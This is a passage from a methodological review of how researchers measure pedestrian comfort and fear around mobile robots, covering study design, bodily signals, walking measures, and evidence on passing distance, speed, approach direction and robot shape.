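In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) placed 70 robots in homes for up to six months and found that people's ratings fell at first and rose later. Which encounter to measure depends on who will meet the robot. The first matters most for an airport visitor, but the hundredth may matter most for a nurse who shares a corridor with the robot.

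Repetition also creates order effects. If everyone meets the slow robot before the fast one, habituation will make the fast one seem less disturbing than it is. To counter this, researchers usually have half the participants meet the robots in the opposite order. With nine conditions, Agrawal and colleagues used a Williams Latin square, a set of orders in which each condition follows every other one equally often. This evens out gradual habituation, but it can't correct the responses of someone who was badly frightened by the first robot and is still tense when meeting the second.

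### The driver nobody sees

In many staged encounters, a person secretly drives the robot, a method researchers call Wizard of Oz. In Hauser and colleagues' encounters at the door, one researcher pretended to start the robot from a laptop while another steered it from a hiding place. The volunteers in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* also believed the robot was moving by itself.

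A hidden human driver can make the robot behave in ways that its software can't yet manage. Researchers let participants believe the robot is driving itself because people approach a robot differently if they think someone is controlling it, according to research cited in *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). But a human driver sees that a walker is about to step left and makes room without thinking about it. The comfort ratings then partly measure the driver's courtesy, which the software may not reproduce. Researchers should report who was driving, tell participants afterwards, and repeat the test with the real software before drawing conclusions about it.

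### How many people

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new planner improves comfort by half a point on a five-point scale, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The team accepts the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If separate groups meet the two planners, the number needed in each group is roughly

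n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² = 2 × 7.84 × 4 ≈ 63

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data gives 64 people per group, or 128 in total.

If everyone meets both planners, the team can compare each person's two ratings, so habitually generous or harsh raters no longer add noise to the result. The number of people needed then depends on how strongly the two ratings correlate. With a correlation of 0.5, the differences between the two ratings also have a standard deviation of 1, and about 34 people are enough. With a correlation of 0.2, the team would need about 53. Miller and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between people's two stopping distances, so 0.5 is a plausible guess, although the correlation between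 ratings may be different.

Most of the studies above are smaller than this. With one rating per person, two groups of 16, as in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort*, can reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. The same limit applies to ten people who each rate both robots, as in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment*. That study found no significant difference in comfort between planners with and without prediction, but the planners could still differ by an amount that pedestrians would care about.

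Repeating trials with the same participants gives a steadier estimate of how those people feel, but it adds no new people, so it helps less than the total number of trials suggests. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment* had 200 trials, and *Safe Spot* put each of its 21 participants through 32.

A cheap online study can show beforehand whether an in-person one is feasible. Hauser and colleagues calculated from their video ratings that 22 people would be enough to detect, with 95 per cent power, a difference between the robot that turned and asked and the one that waited. They would have needed 6,902 people to detect a difference between a robot that only spoke and one that only turned its head.

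### Where staging has to stop

Researchers are not allowed to terrify participants to measure fear. University ethics committees review these experiments, participants give consent, and the robot usually has an emergency stop. These safeguards are appropriate, but they mean that staged encounters produce plenty of data on mild unease and very little on fear.

*Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort* shows how hard it is to make people very uncomfortable in a staged encounter. The researchers chose a speed of 2.8 metres per second, about twice walking pace, to "push the pedestrians to their limits", but average comfort was still 3.56 out of 5, above the middle of the scale. Giving consent probably makes people calmer, because they know that a robot is coming and that somebody has checked it. Careful researchers may also exclude people with heart conditions, who could be the most likely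 to end up in hospital after a fright.

Virtual reality lets people experience robot failures that would be too dangerous to stage, as Dallas and colleagues note, but it can still frighten them, so the ethical limit still applies. Simulations without human participants avoid that limit. Researchers can run a simulated robot round the same corner ten thousand times and count how often it comes within half a metre of a simulated pedestrian. This shows how often a robot might frighten someone, but not how badly, because any fear in the simulated pedestrians is a programmer's assumption.

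Unlike staged encounters, incident records can document serious harm. The Macau case shows that a robot can put someone in hospital without touching her, which no ethics committee would let a laboratory demonstrate. But the news reports don't give the robot's distance or speed, and nobody can calculate an incident rate from them because they omit how many people the robot had passed without trouble. Records also miss people who were frightened but went home without reporting it. They are most useful for choosing what to stage next. To follow up the Macau case, a team could have a robot slowly approach forewarned volunteers from behind, with and without a warning sound, and measure how far away it is when they first notice it.

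## Recording bodily signals and changes in walking

Unlike a questionnaire filled in afterwards, body sensors and recordings of how a person walks cover the whole encounter without anyone having to stop and answer. But this evidence is indirect, because researchers have to infer whether the person was uncomfortable from sweat, heartbeats or tracked positions.

### What each signal registers

Most of these signals reflect arousal, a state of alertness that can be pleasant or unpleasant. They differ in how quickly they respond and in what else affects them:

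| Signal | What it registers | How fast it responds | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Sweating | A few seconds | Heat, exertion, loose electrodes |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | A few beats | Walking, talking, standing up |
| Heart rate variability | Variation in the time between beats | Needs a recording of tens of seconds or more | Breathing, walking |
| Pupil size | Arousal and mental effort | About a second | Light |
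| Brain activity (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | A fraction of a second | Movements of the eyes, jaw and neck |
| Facial expression | Activity of the facial muscles | Under a second | Talking, politeness |

The delay in skin conductance matters when the person and the robot are both moving. *The Immersive Virtual Reality Lab* looked for the largest response between one and four seconds after an event. If a robot moving at 1 metre per second approaches someone walking towards it at 1.3 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 2.3 to 9.2 metres in that time. A response recorded as they pass may therefore be a reaction to the robot's first appearance, when they were still several metres apart.

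Different bodily signals can give different results. In *Studying the influence of single social interactions on approach and avoidance behavior*, a virtual person reacted to participants in a friendly or an unfriendly way. After the unfriendly reaction, participants' hearts sped up and then slowed down, and their pupils widened, but their skin conductance did not differ significantly. A second experiment gave the same results. Researchers who recorded only skin conductance would have missed the effect, and those who averaged heart rate over the whole meeting might have missed it too.

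### Fear, interest and effort

Skin conductance, a measure of arousal, sometimes rises and falls with discomfort. In *Psychological and physiological evidence for an initial ‘Rough Sketch’ calculation*, 18 people saw a person or a virtual figure at different distances, and their skin conductance followed much the same pattern as their discomfort ratings. But interest also raises skin conductance. *Spectator to a Meeting of Minds* reports that people's skin conductance rose when they made eye contact with a small humanoid robot. Activity also increased in the muscle that produces a smile and decreased in the muscle that produces a frown, so they were probably enjoying themselves. Their heart rate responses did not differ between when the robot made eye contact and when it looked away.

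Some researchers measure arousal and displeasure separately. Kagawa, Matsuhira and colleagues used EEG and heartbeats to rate people's reactions to an approaching robot on both scales. Toyohashi University of Technology (2026) reports that people avoiding a virtual robot found its unpredictable movements unpleasant and highly arousing, though the experiment involved only one robot in a simple space.

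Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, recorded such signals with real robots. Seventeen people sat in an apartment while one or two robot dogs walked through it, travelling along a route or searching the rooms. Participants wore a heart sensor on the chest and a skin-conductance sensor on the wrist. They watched a relaxing nature video before and after the eight robot trials, which gave the researchers a baseline.

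Participants had more frequent skin-conductance responses with the robots than during the videos (p = 0.0004), and more when the robots were travelling than when they were searching (p = 0.016). Whether participants sat alone or with someone else made no significant difference (p = 0.50). A comparison across participants indicated more stress with two robots than with one, but a comparison within each person found no significant difference (p = 0.14). The researchers also trained a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories, and tested it on people whose data they had not used to train it. It correctly identified 82.5 per cent of the robot trials and 70 per cent of the video sessions.

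These results show that people's bodies respond differently to robot dogs than to a nature video, but the difference may not be fear. The robots were also new, noisy and moving, and a person walking through the room might have had some of the same effect. The researchers chose their main measures after checking which ones best separated robot trials from videos, so the first p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Participants rated their own stress after each trial, but the paper analyses only the signals, so it is unclear whether the ratings agreed with them.

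Gupta and colleagues' participants were sitting down. Walking raises the heart rate and makes people sweat, so someone who hurries past a robot may look frightened on the recording. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) therefore measures how often older adults have skin-conductance responses when they walk without the robot, and subtracts this rate from the rate when a humanoid guides them. The analysis also excludes periods when they were turning round or being interviewed. This removes much of the effect of walking, provided that people walk at a similar pace both times, but it does not separate fear from interest.

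### Movement as evidence

People also react to robots by slowing down, swerving, stopping, giving way or glancing at them. Some signs come before the person changes course. *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* (Yamauchi, Tamura and colleagues, 2025) found that when a robot drove straight at people, they twisted at the waist towards the side they would dodge to. The twist could help a robot choose the other side, but it doesn't show whether the person minded.

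Stopping and looking are especially ambiguous. For *Facial Features Integration in Last Mile Delivery Robots* (2024), researchers watched pedestrians meet a delivery robot on an Austrian campus. They recorded eye contact, stopping and "experimenting", which included blocking the robot's path, talking to it and taking pictures. They recorded smiles and visible discomfort separately from these behaviours, which is sensible because a student might stop either to photograph the robot or in alarm.

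Two common path measures summarise the person's movement over a whole encounter instead of the robot's.

**Human path irregularity** is the amount of unnecessary turning per metre walked, measured by comparing the person's heading with the direction of their goal. Suppose a woman is walking 8 metres straight to a shelf. To get round a robot, she turns 20 degrees left, then 40 degrees right, then 20 degrees left again. That makes 80 degrees, or 1.4 radians, of unnecessary turning, so her path irregularity is about 0.17 radians per metre, compared with zero without the robot.

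**Human average acceleration** reflects sudden changes in speed. If the woman instead brakes from 1.2 metres per second to a halt in one second and later takes one second to regain that speed, she slows down or speeds up at 1.2 metres per second squared for two seconds in total. Over a ten-second walk, the average is 0.24 metres per second squared.

### How would the person have walked otherwise?

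A swerve or a drop in walking speed means little without a baseline, because people also swerve around puddles and slow down to read their phones. In *SACSoN*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose comparing what a person does with what they would have done if the robot had not intruded. They call the difference the counterfactual perturbation, and they trained a robot to keep it small.

Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the robot, so the researchers trained a model to predict where a pedestrian will walk. They gave it data from 75 hours of robot driving in offices, with more than 4,000 encounters, plus simulated walks. For each moment, the model predicts the pedestrian's next eight positions twice, once with the robot carrying out its plan and once with the robot standing still to give way. The perturbation is the average squared distance between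 the two predictions:

perturbation = (1/8) × sum of (position if robot gives way − position if robot carries on)²

If the predictions differ by 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres, the perturbation is 0.44 ÷ 8 = 0.055 square metres.

The second prediction assumes a stationary robot, although the original question was about a robot that had not intruded at all. If the robot has parked in a doorway, everyone has to squeeze past it, but the perturbation is zero because the robot's plan is to stay where it is. Hirose and colleagues acknowledge that the principle could extend to an absent robot. Their method also considers only the nearest moving pedestrian, so it ignores a person standing at a noticeboard and the robot's effect on a group.

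In 15 test runs, the trained robot collided with pedestrians once, compared with 20 times for an earlier method. It spent 58 seconds in people's personal space instead of 85, and 17 people rated it more highly. But the researchers had also trained it to keep its distance from people, so the improvement may not be due to the perturbation measure. They did not report how much the robot perturbed people in those runs.

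Researchers can also use other pedestrians as the baseline. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) used recordings of crowds in Europe, North America and Asia to compare people about to pass close to a robot with people about to pass close to another person. In the main dataset, which included about 12,000 moving pedestrians, average turning rates differed by less than about 2 degrees per second, and differences in acceleration were also tiny. But people left up to 0.23 metres more space around the robot. The researchers suggest that people make small, early adjustments that add up. A measure of sharp turns or braking would miss this avoidance. The robot in this dataset carried a passenger, so people may have treated it partly as they would a wheelchair user.

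The right baseline depends on the question. Comparison with an empty corridor measures the robot's whole effect on people's movement, comparison with a stationary robot measures the effect of its motion, and comparison with another pedestrian shows whether the robot is worse than a person would be.

### Smoother walking, more discomfort

*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, January 2026) reports a large experiment that recorded both people's movements and their feelings. Pairs of people built towers of coloured blocks in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot moved between the same workstations at up to 0.3 metres per second. Of the 80 people analysed, 40 worked at the University of Michigan with a slim robot weighing 24.5 kilograms, and 40 worked at a laboratory in Toulouse with a bulky one weighing 227 kilograms.

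Each pair completed five trials, averaging about three and a half minutes, and the robot predicted people's movements differently in each. In one trial it ignored people, in another it assumed they would stay where they were, and in a third it assumed they would keep the same speed and direction. The other two used more elaborate models, HST (a neural network trained on pedestrian data) and CoHAN (a planner that assumes people and robots will cooperate to avoid each other). After each trial, participants rated discomfort on RoSAS and workload on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire covering mental and physical demands, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

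The measures agreed best about CoHAN. People took less direct paths with it than with any other method. They also reported more discomfort than with the two simple assumptions, and more frustration than when the robot assumed they would stand still. Elsewhere, movement and discomfort often disagreed:

| Comparison | How people moved | Discomfort they reported |
|---|---|---|
| CoHAN against the two simple assumptions | Less directly | More |
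| HST against the two simple assumptions | More smoothly | No significant difference |
| Robot ignoring people against HST | More smoothly | More |
| Michigan against Toulouse | More smoothly and directly | More |
| Smaller prediction errors against larger ones | More smoothly | No significant difference |

Workload ratings did not resolve the disagreements, because they were not significantly related to the size of the prediction errors and did not differ significantly between HST and the other methods.

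A robot that ignores people holds its course, which may explain why people moved so smoothly around it. One participant wrote that it "seemed more predictable". People can plan around such a robot and still dislike doing so. In Michigan, participants often reached around the small robot instead of yielding to it. The robot sometimes got stuck near a workstation and repeatedly blocked them. They still moved efficiently, but the encounters were uncomfortable. The two sites also differed in their robots, participants' ages and probably culture, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference in discomfort.

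Stratton and colleagues also measured who gave way, using a score called responsibility. It is positive when a person or robot moves to avoid a predicted collision and negative when they move towards one. In Michigan, people averaged −0.04 towards the robot and the robot averaged 0.03 towards them. In Toulouse, the figures were 0.02 and 0.18. People yielded more to the robot in Toulouse than in Michigan but reported less discomfort, the opposite of what we would expect if yielding were a sign of discomfort.

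### Can a program read people's reactions?

A program might find patterns that simple measures miss. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) had 60 people follow a robot through a virtual warehouse. The robot sometimes spun on the spot or went the wrong way. The simulation paused repeatedly so participants could rate, from 1 to 5, how competent the robot was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were. Their headsets recorded their gaze and their eye and lip movements.

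The researchers gave several programs the last eight seconds before each rating. They also asked 100 people to guess the ratings from animations of the same data. On 120 test examples, the most successful program overall, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), and the human guessers gave exactly the right rating this often:

| Rating | Guesser | Face only | Positions and gaze | Both |
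|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Program | 33% | 52% | 52% |
| Competence | People | 19% | 40% | 42% |
| Surprise | Program | 30% | 40% | 34% |
| Surprise | People | 20% | 30% | 32% |
| Clear intentions | Program | 37% | 43% | 41% |
| Clear intentions | People | 21% | 37% | 41% |

Random guessing was right about 20 per cent of the time. Facial data alone helped the program a little, but adding it to the position data did not improve accuracy. Predictions improved when the programs only had to separate poor ratings from the rest. The F1 score has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. For people whose data was not used to train the programs, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.62.

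Zhang and colleagues then asked 45 passers-by on a campus to follow a real robot. The researchers used only position and movement data, partly because faces were often out of view. F1 scores for the two-way classification were about 0.6 but varied greatly between people.

The position data included the robot's goal and where everything was relative to the robot, so a program could have predicted a low rating by detecting that the robot was spinning or going the wrong way, without using any information from the person. The results therefore don't show that people's movements reveal how they feel about a robot. The three ratings were closely related, so the programs were largely predicting a general opinion of the robot as a guide. None of the questions were about fear or discomfort. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026), which reuses the data, leaves out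 the surprise ratings because surprise can be good or bad.

### Contented swerves and frightened stillness

Inferring discomfort from movement can produce false alarms. Someone who steps around a robot may be content. A child who zigzags in front of a delivery robot to see what it will do has a very irregular path but may be enjoying the encounter.

The opposite error, missing real fear, is more serious. Suppose fear makes the woman walking to the shelf stop for 20 seconds before going on. She has made no unnecessary turns, so her path irregularity is zero. Her average acceleration falls from 0.24 to 0.08 metres per second squared, because the same braking and restarting are now averaged over 30 seconds instead of 10. A longer stop would lower the average further and make her walk appear even smoother. Researchers should therefore record stops and their duration separately.

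People can also feel more afraid without changing their walking speed. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, Haney, Ammons and Choi (2026) had 56 people load boxes onto a virtual warehouse robot. When the robot moved at 1.5 metres per second, average fear was 1.29 out of 6 if people and robot had to come round the end of a shelf, compared with 1.05 on a straight path, and average surprise was 1.72 compared with 1.28. Average walking speed did not differ significantly with the robot's speed or the path, so a study that recorded only walking speed would have missed these differences. However, the fear was slight, and the virtual room was less than 4 metres wide, which left people little space to change how they walked.

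### Combining signals with ratings

Researchers should choose their baselines and thresholds before collecting data and keep the results separate instead of blending them into one index. For sudden reactions, they could adopt Wojcikiewicz and colleagues' threshold, a turn of more than 45 degrees or a change in speed of more than 2 kilometres per hour within a second. The following rule then covers the possible combinations:

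1. If a person reports discomfort, count it as discomfort, even if their path was smooth and their pulse steady.
2. If a person slowed, stopped or detoured because of the robot, count an intrusion on their path, whatever rating they gave.
3. If a person shows strong arousal or stops abruptly but reports no discomfort, play back the recording and ask what happened. If they can't say, or if nobody can ask them, record the reaction as unexplained.

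For example, suppose a robot overtakes a man in a corridor. His skin conductance rises three seconds after the robot comes into view, he stops for two seconds, and he gives the lowest discomfort rating. The researchers should record a two-second intrusion and no reported discomfort, then ask him about the rise in arousal. If he had given a high rating, the timing of the signal would suggest that his discomfort began when the robot appeared beside him.

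## Choosing distances, speeds and directions of approach

Past experiments suggest which distances, speeds and directions of approach to test and what scores to expect, but mostly for one feature at a time. *Advancing a taxonomy for proxemics in robot social navigation* (Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad, 2025) reviewed 34 experiments. Of these, 25 took place in laboratories and only one outdoors, and 23 varied a single feature. Researchers therefore know much more about how close a slow robot can pass than about how close a fast one can approach from behind.

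### How much room to leave

*Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots* (Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt, 2006) tested three passing distances in a corridor 2.5 metres wide. Ten people from a Stockholm university each walked towards a robot moving at 0.6 metres per second, twice for each distance. The robot began to move aside when the person was 6 metres away and aimed to leave a gap of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 metres. The 0.4-metre gap had the highest average comfort rating, 4.25 out of 5, although the researchers warned that their results were not entirely statistically significant.

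They read this as a sign that people want robots to stay out of Hall's intimate zone, which ends at 0.45 metres. But all three gaps were inside that zone, and people were fairly comfortable at 0.4 metres. The gap setting also changed how the robot behaved, because a person's own sidestep counted towards the gap. At the smaller settings the robot often didn't need to move, and some people complained that it was ignoring them. The widest gap may have scored well partly because the robot visibly made way.

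Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology tested a wider range of passing distances in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022). In their first experiment, 32 people walked past Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, which moved at 0.35 metres per second. Average comfort rose from 4.12 out of 7 when the robot passed at 50 centimetres to 6.65 at 110 centimetres. Beyond 90 centimetres, adding another 10 centimetres made no significant difference to comfort.

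The order of the trials affected the scores too. Over the same set of distances, average comfort was 6.19 when the robot passed further away each time and 5.64 when it passed closer each time. People were probably comparing each pass with the one before, so shuffling the distances is better.

Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021), in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, give a formula for the way comfort rises and then levels off:

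comfort = 1 + a × (1 − exp(−d² ÷ 2s²))

Here d is the distance, a sets how high comfort can go, and s sets how gradually comfort rises with distance. For Pepper passing in front of someone standing still, a was 6.15 and s was 41.5 centimetres, so the formula gives a comfort of 4.2 at 50 centimetres and 6.6 at 90 centimetres. A team can test three or four distances, fit the curve and estimate the values in between, though the curve is less reliable outside the range tested.

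The Eindhoven distances are all measured from the centre of the person to the centre of the robot. In the walking experiment, a comfort score of 6 corresponded to 80 centimetres between centres, which left a gap of about 36 centimetres between the person's side and the robot's. A team that mistook the 80 centimetres for the gap would leave more than twice as much room as the participants had. Reports should give the gap and the sizes of the robot and the person.

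### Why Hall's zones fit badly

People rated a gap of 36 centimetres 6 out of 7, even though it is inside Hall's intimate zone, which he associated with embracing and whispering. Hall's zones describe how far apart people stand for different kinds of interaction. In a conversation, distance affects whether people can touch, how loudly they have to speak and how much eye contact they make. A passing floor scrubber is beside a person for only a second or two and does not interact with them.

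Buildings often lack room for the larger zones. *Look Further* planned for apartment hallways 1.6 metres wide and a delivery robot 65 centimetres wide. That leaves 95 centimetres for the person and all the gaps, so the robot could not pass a resident at 1.2 metres, where Hall's social zone begins.

Hall's zones should suit a robot that approaches someone to interact, but even then the results vary. Neggers and colleagues describe experiments in which about 40 per cent of participants were comfortable with a robot closer than 45 centimetres, and another in which older people wanted a small humanoid to stop 1.6 to 1.8 metres away. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* also notes that the zones differ between people and robots. Hall's figures are useful for describing distances, but a robot that keeps to them may still make people uncomfortable.

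### How fast to go

In the second experiment of *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, 21 people walked beside the path of a transport robot that moved at 0.35 to 1.7 metres per second. Comfort generally fell as speed rose. However, participants rated the slowest speed as less comfortable than expected from this trend, possibly because they had to wait for the robot to finish.

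Delivery companies want to go faster than that. In *No Need for Speed?* (2025), Song, Preuschoff and colleagues tested a delivery robot at 1 to 7 miles per hour in a university corridor. People stood beside an open door and stepped through it when the robot felt too close. These are some of the average results, with comfort and safety rated from 1 to 7:

| Robot's speed | Distance when people stepped aside | Time until the robot would have arrived | Comfort | Safety |
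|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mph (0.4 m/s) | 1.48 m | 3.3 s | 5.48 | 6.33 |
| 3 mph (1.3 m/s) | 2.40 m | 1.8 s | 5.31 | 5.10 |
| 5 mph (2.2 m/s) | 3.36 m | 1.5 s | 3.31 | 3.27 |
| 7 mph (3.1 m/s) | 4.56 m | 1.5 s | 2.84 | 2.60 |

The times are calculated from the average distances. People stepped aside when a faster robot was farther away, but they still had less time before it would have reached them, which may be one reason they felt less safe.

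When participants compared videos of all seven speeds, their preferred speed averaged 3.63 miles per hour (1.6 metres per second), slightly above walking pace. More than a quarter chose 1 or 2 miles per hour, many because it gave them time to react, but the most popular single choice was 5 miles per hour. Some who liked faster robots thought the slow ones looked faulty. Researchers who ask only about safety will find that slower is better, so it is worth also asking which speed people would choose.

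The paper's abstract gives 48 participants for the video study and 11 for the live one, while its discussion gives 74 and 26. Comfort fell enough as speed increased that the trend holds despite this uncertainty, but the exact averages may not be reliable.

Changes of speed can bother people more than speed itself. Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem (2024), in *Exploring Human Preferences for Adapting Inappropriate Robot Navigation Behaviors*, had 12 people with design experience press a button whenever a small wheeled robot behaved inappropriately. Of 139 reports, 59 were about blocking and 48 about accelerating. Participants mentioned speed as a factor 14 times, and 12 of those times they meant that the robot was too slow or had stopped. A hidden operator controlled the robot according to a script, so these counts don't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use, but they are a reason to record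 acceleration and blockages separately from average speed.

### When to signal

Song and colleagues propose using the distance at which people stepped aside as the minimum distance for a warning signal. With x as the robot's speed in miles per hour, their two formulas are:

- distance in metres = 0.93 + 0.53x, from the live encounters
- distance in metres = 4.34 + 0.65x, from the videos

At the preferred speed of 3.63 miles per hour, these give 2.9 metres and 6.7 metres. Part of the difference arises because the camera in the videos moved towards the robot at 0.84 metres per second, while people in the live encounters stood still. After allowing for that, viewers of the videos still left about 2.7 seconds before contact, compared with about 1.8 seconds for people in the live encounters.

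The live formula is better evidence about real robots, but the distance it gives is too short for a signal. It describes where the robot was when people were already getting out of the way, and they need time before that to notice and understand a signal. One extra second at 1.6 metres per second adds 1.6 metres, which brings the distance to about 4.5 metres for someone standing still and attentive. Someone walking towards the robot needs more distance. No robot in the study gave a signal, so the formula still needs testing with lights or sounds.

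A robot can also signal by moving aside early. In a pilot for *Look Further*, ten people met a delivery robot that moved from the middle of a hallway to one side at various distances from them. Moving over at 6 metres felt uncomfortably close, and some found 10 metres confusing, presumably because they didn't connect the movement with themselves. The researchers therefore chose 8 metres and tested it with 42 employees.

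In a straight hallway, the employees rated the early move at 5.15 out of 7 for safety, significantly higher than stopping, slowing down or avoiding people only at short range. But the robot that moved early also travelled 20 centimetres closer to the wall, and the extra room may have raised its score. At a blind corner, where the robot could not detect people from far away, no behaviour was clearly best.

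The 8 metres and the 2.9 metres are compatible, because 8 metres is a distance at which a robot can usefully begin a slow manoeuvre, while 2.9 metres is the distance at which people lose patience.

### In front, beside or behind

Neggers and colleagues had 20 people stand still while Pepper passed in front of them, behind them or to one side. Another 21 people did the same with a box-shaped transport robot. Both robots moved at 0.35 metres per second. Average comfort was 5.47 out of 7 when Pepper passed in front and 4.19 when it passed behind. With the transport robot the difference was smaller, 5.36 against 4.87. Comfort when the robot passed to one side was in between.

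More room does not fully make up for passing behind someone. The curve fitted to comfort ratings for Pepper passing behind people levels off at 4.9, so if it holds beyond the 90 centimetres tested, no distance would bring average comfort up to 5. Some participants explained that they could hear the robot and even feel the floor vibrate but couldn't see where it was going. The participants had nothing to do but judge the robot, whereas a man reading a noticeboard might not notice a robot behind him, or might get a much worse fright when he turned round.

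Walking people also disliked being overtaken. In the Eindhoven experiment with several speeds, the average rating was 4.55 for overtaking and 5.51 for passing head-on. The head-on average includes slower robots, but overtaking also scored lower at matching speeds. People moved about 16 centimetres away from an overtaking robot and 4 centimetres away from an oncoming one. At 1.25 metres per second, though, the robot often failed to get past in the short room, so some people were rating being followed.

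*Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* found that participants wanted more distance when a robot approached from the front than from behind. This seems to contradict the Eindhoven results, but the Eindhoven robots were passing people rather than approaching them. Someone may want a robot approaching from the front to stop further away, and still dislike one passing behind them. Scores for one manoeuvre therefore shouldn't be used to choose distances for the other.

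The same study found that people wanted the same distance whether sitting or standing. It is one exploratory experiment, and its seated volunteers could get up, which some wheelchair users can't.

There is little evidence that the left or right side matters. Ratings in the Eindhoven speed experiment differed by side, but a fault made the robot drift about 15 centimetres to its left, and it scored lower on the sides where it drifted towards people. An apparent preference for one side is therefore a reason to check that the robot drives straight.

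### The robot's body

Recent evidence is mixed on whether taller robots are more frightening. Haney and colleagues varied the height of their virtual warehouse robot from 0.5 to 1.5 metres and found no significant effect on fear or surprise. However, average fear was close to the minimum in every condition, which would have made a difference hard to detect. People may also worry less about a tall robot that is helping them and can't fall on them.

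In *Assessing Perceived Discomfort and Proxemic Behavior towards Robots*, Herzog, Nertinger and colleagues (2023) used augmented reality, which adds a virtual robot to a view of the real room. A real humanoid service robot, a virtual copy of the same size and two smaller virtual copies approached the same 32 people. People kept the largest robot further away than the smaller ones but reported no more discomfort with it. They may have been using distance to limit their discomfort, in which case a researcher who fixed the distance might find a difference in discomfort. People also kept the virtual robot further away than the real one, as in virtual reality.

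A robot's size changes with its posture. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), a humanoid 1.18 metres tall walked at 0.4 metres per second towards 41 seated people, who clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest distance that felt comfortable. They stopped it at an average of 62 to 66 centimetres when its arms were down and about 98 centimetres when its arms were stretched 45 centimetres in front. They also rated the robot as less comfortable with its arms stretched out (about 3.0 out of 7, compared with 4.2).

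These distances are measured from the robot's centre, so the arms' reach explains much of the 31 to 36 centimetre difference. Because the arms reached 45 centimetres, the hands ended up 9 to 14 centimetres closer to people than the front of the robot had been with its arms down. A planner that measured only from the robot's centre would not account for how close the hands came.

None of these experiments varied noise on its own, although 29 of 41 participants in Gao and colleagues' study said sound affected when they stopped the robot. Sound can warn people that a robot is behind them, but it can also alarm them, so it would be useful to compare loud, quiet and silent versions of a robot.

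A humanoid shape may make people more wary. *SensHRPS* (2025) cites earlier research in which people often gave taller or more human-like robots more space. Neggers and colleagues had different people rate each of their two robots, and the ratings differed significantly only when the robots passed behind people, where the humanoid scored lower. In *Robots in the City* (2026), some of the 25 people who judged street safety in Korea worried that a humanoid might malfunction or that they couldn't tell what it was for. One woman in her twenties wrote that meeting a humanoid on a street at night would be "very scary", a reaction that a daytime test in a laboratory corridor does little to measure.

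Legs alone don't seem to determine how people react to a robot. In *Safe Spot*, people felt safer near the same four-legged robot when it behaved submissively than when it behaved dominantly. *Non-verbal Interaction and Interface with a Quadruped Robot* (2024) describes a smaller four-legged robot as unthreatening and "adorable". The only direct comparison with wheels here comes from *Can Quadruped Navigation Robots be Used as Guide Dogs?* (2022), in which blind and partially sighted people generally rated a wheeled guide more highly and found it less demanding. But they were relying on the robot to lead them, so we can't assume passers-by would rate the robots the same way.

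### The person

People differ a great deal, but obvious characteristics such as technical background and experience with robots explain little of the variation. In Pacchierotti and colleagues' experiment, the five people with technical backgrounds slightly preferred a gap of 0.3 metres to one of 0.4, while the other five preferred 0.4, but with only ten participants this is no more than a hint. Song and colleagues found no significant effect of experience with robots in either of their studies. Neither did Haney and colleagues, although only nine of their 56 participants had any such experience.

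Song and colleagues also asked about pets, because earlier research had found that pet owners let robots come closer. They found no significant difference, but they didn't ask what kind of pet people had. Owning some pets, such as lizards, may do little to prepare people for a robot approaching them.

The evidence that attitudes matter is similarly weak. In Haney and colleagues' study, participants with more negative attitudes to robots took longer to walk to the shelf but reported no more fear or surprise. As with height, the very low fear ratings could have hidden an effect.

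Neggers and colleagues found that older people were slightly more comfortable, but the correlation was only 0.13, so age explained less than 2 per cent of the variation. The test also appears to have treated 984 ratings from 41 people as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In Song and colleagues' live encounters, people aged 28 or over felt safer with fast robots than younger people did, but that group was not old. These findings can't be used to predict how a woman in her seventies will react to a humanoid behind her.

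The biggest gap in this section's experiments is that none compared people from different countries. Researchers since Hall have expected culture to matter, and Nahum and colleagues list it among the influences on personal space. A team moving a robot from Eindhoven to Osaka should retest its passing distance and preferred side.

### What to expect, and how sure to be

The comfort scores below are out of 7. The confidence ratings reflect the number of studies, their size and how well they isolated the feature.

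| Feature | Direction of effect | Size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing distance | More room is more comfortable, up to a point | 4.1 at 50 cm and 6.7 at 110 cm between centres | High for slow robots in laboratories |
| Speed | Faster is less comfortable, but very slow can annoy | 5.5 at 1 mph and 2.8 at 7 mph | High for direction, moderate for size |
| Moving aside early | Feels safer in a straight hallway | Safety of 5.15 when the robot moves at 8 m | Moderate |
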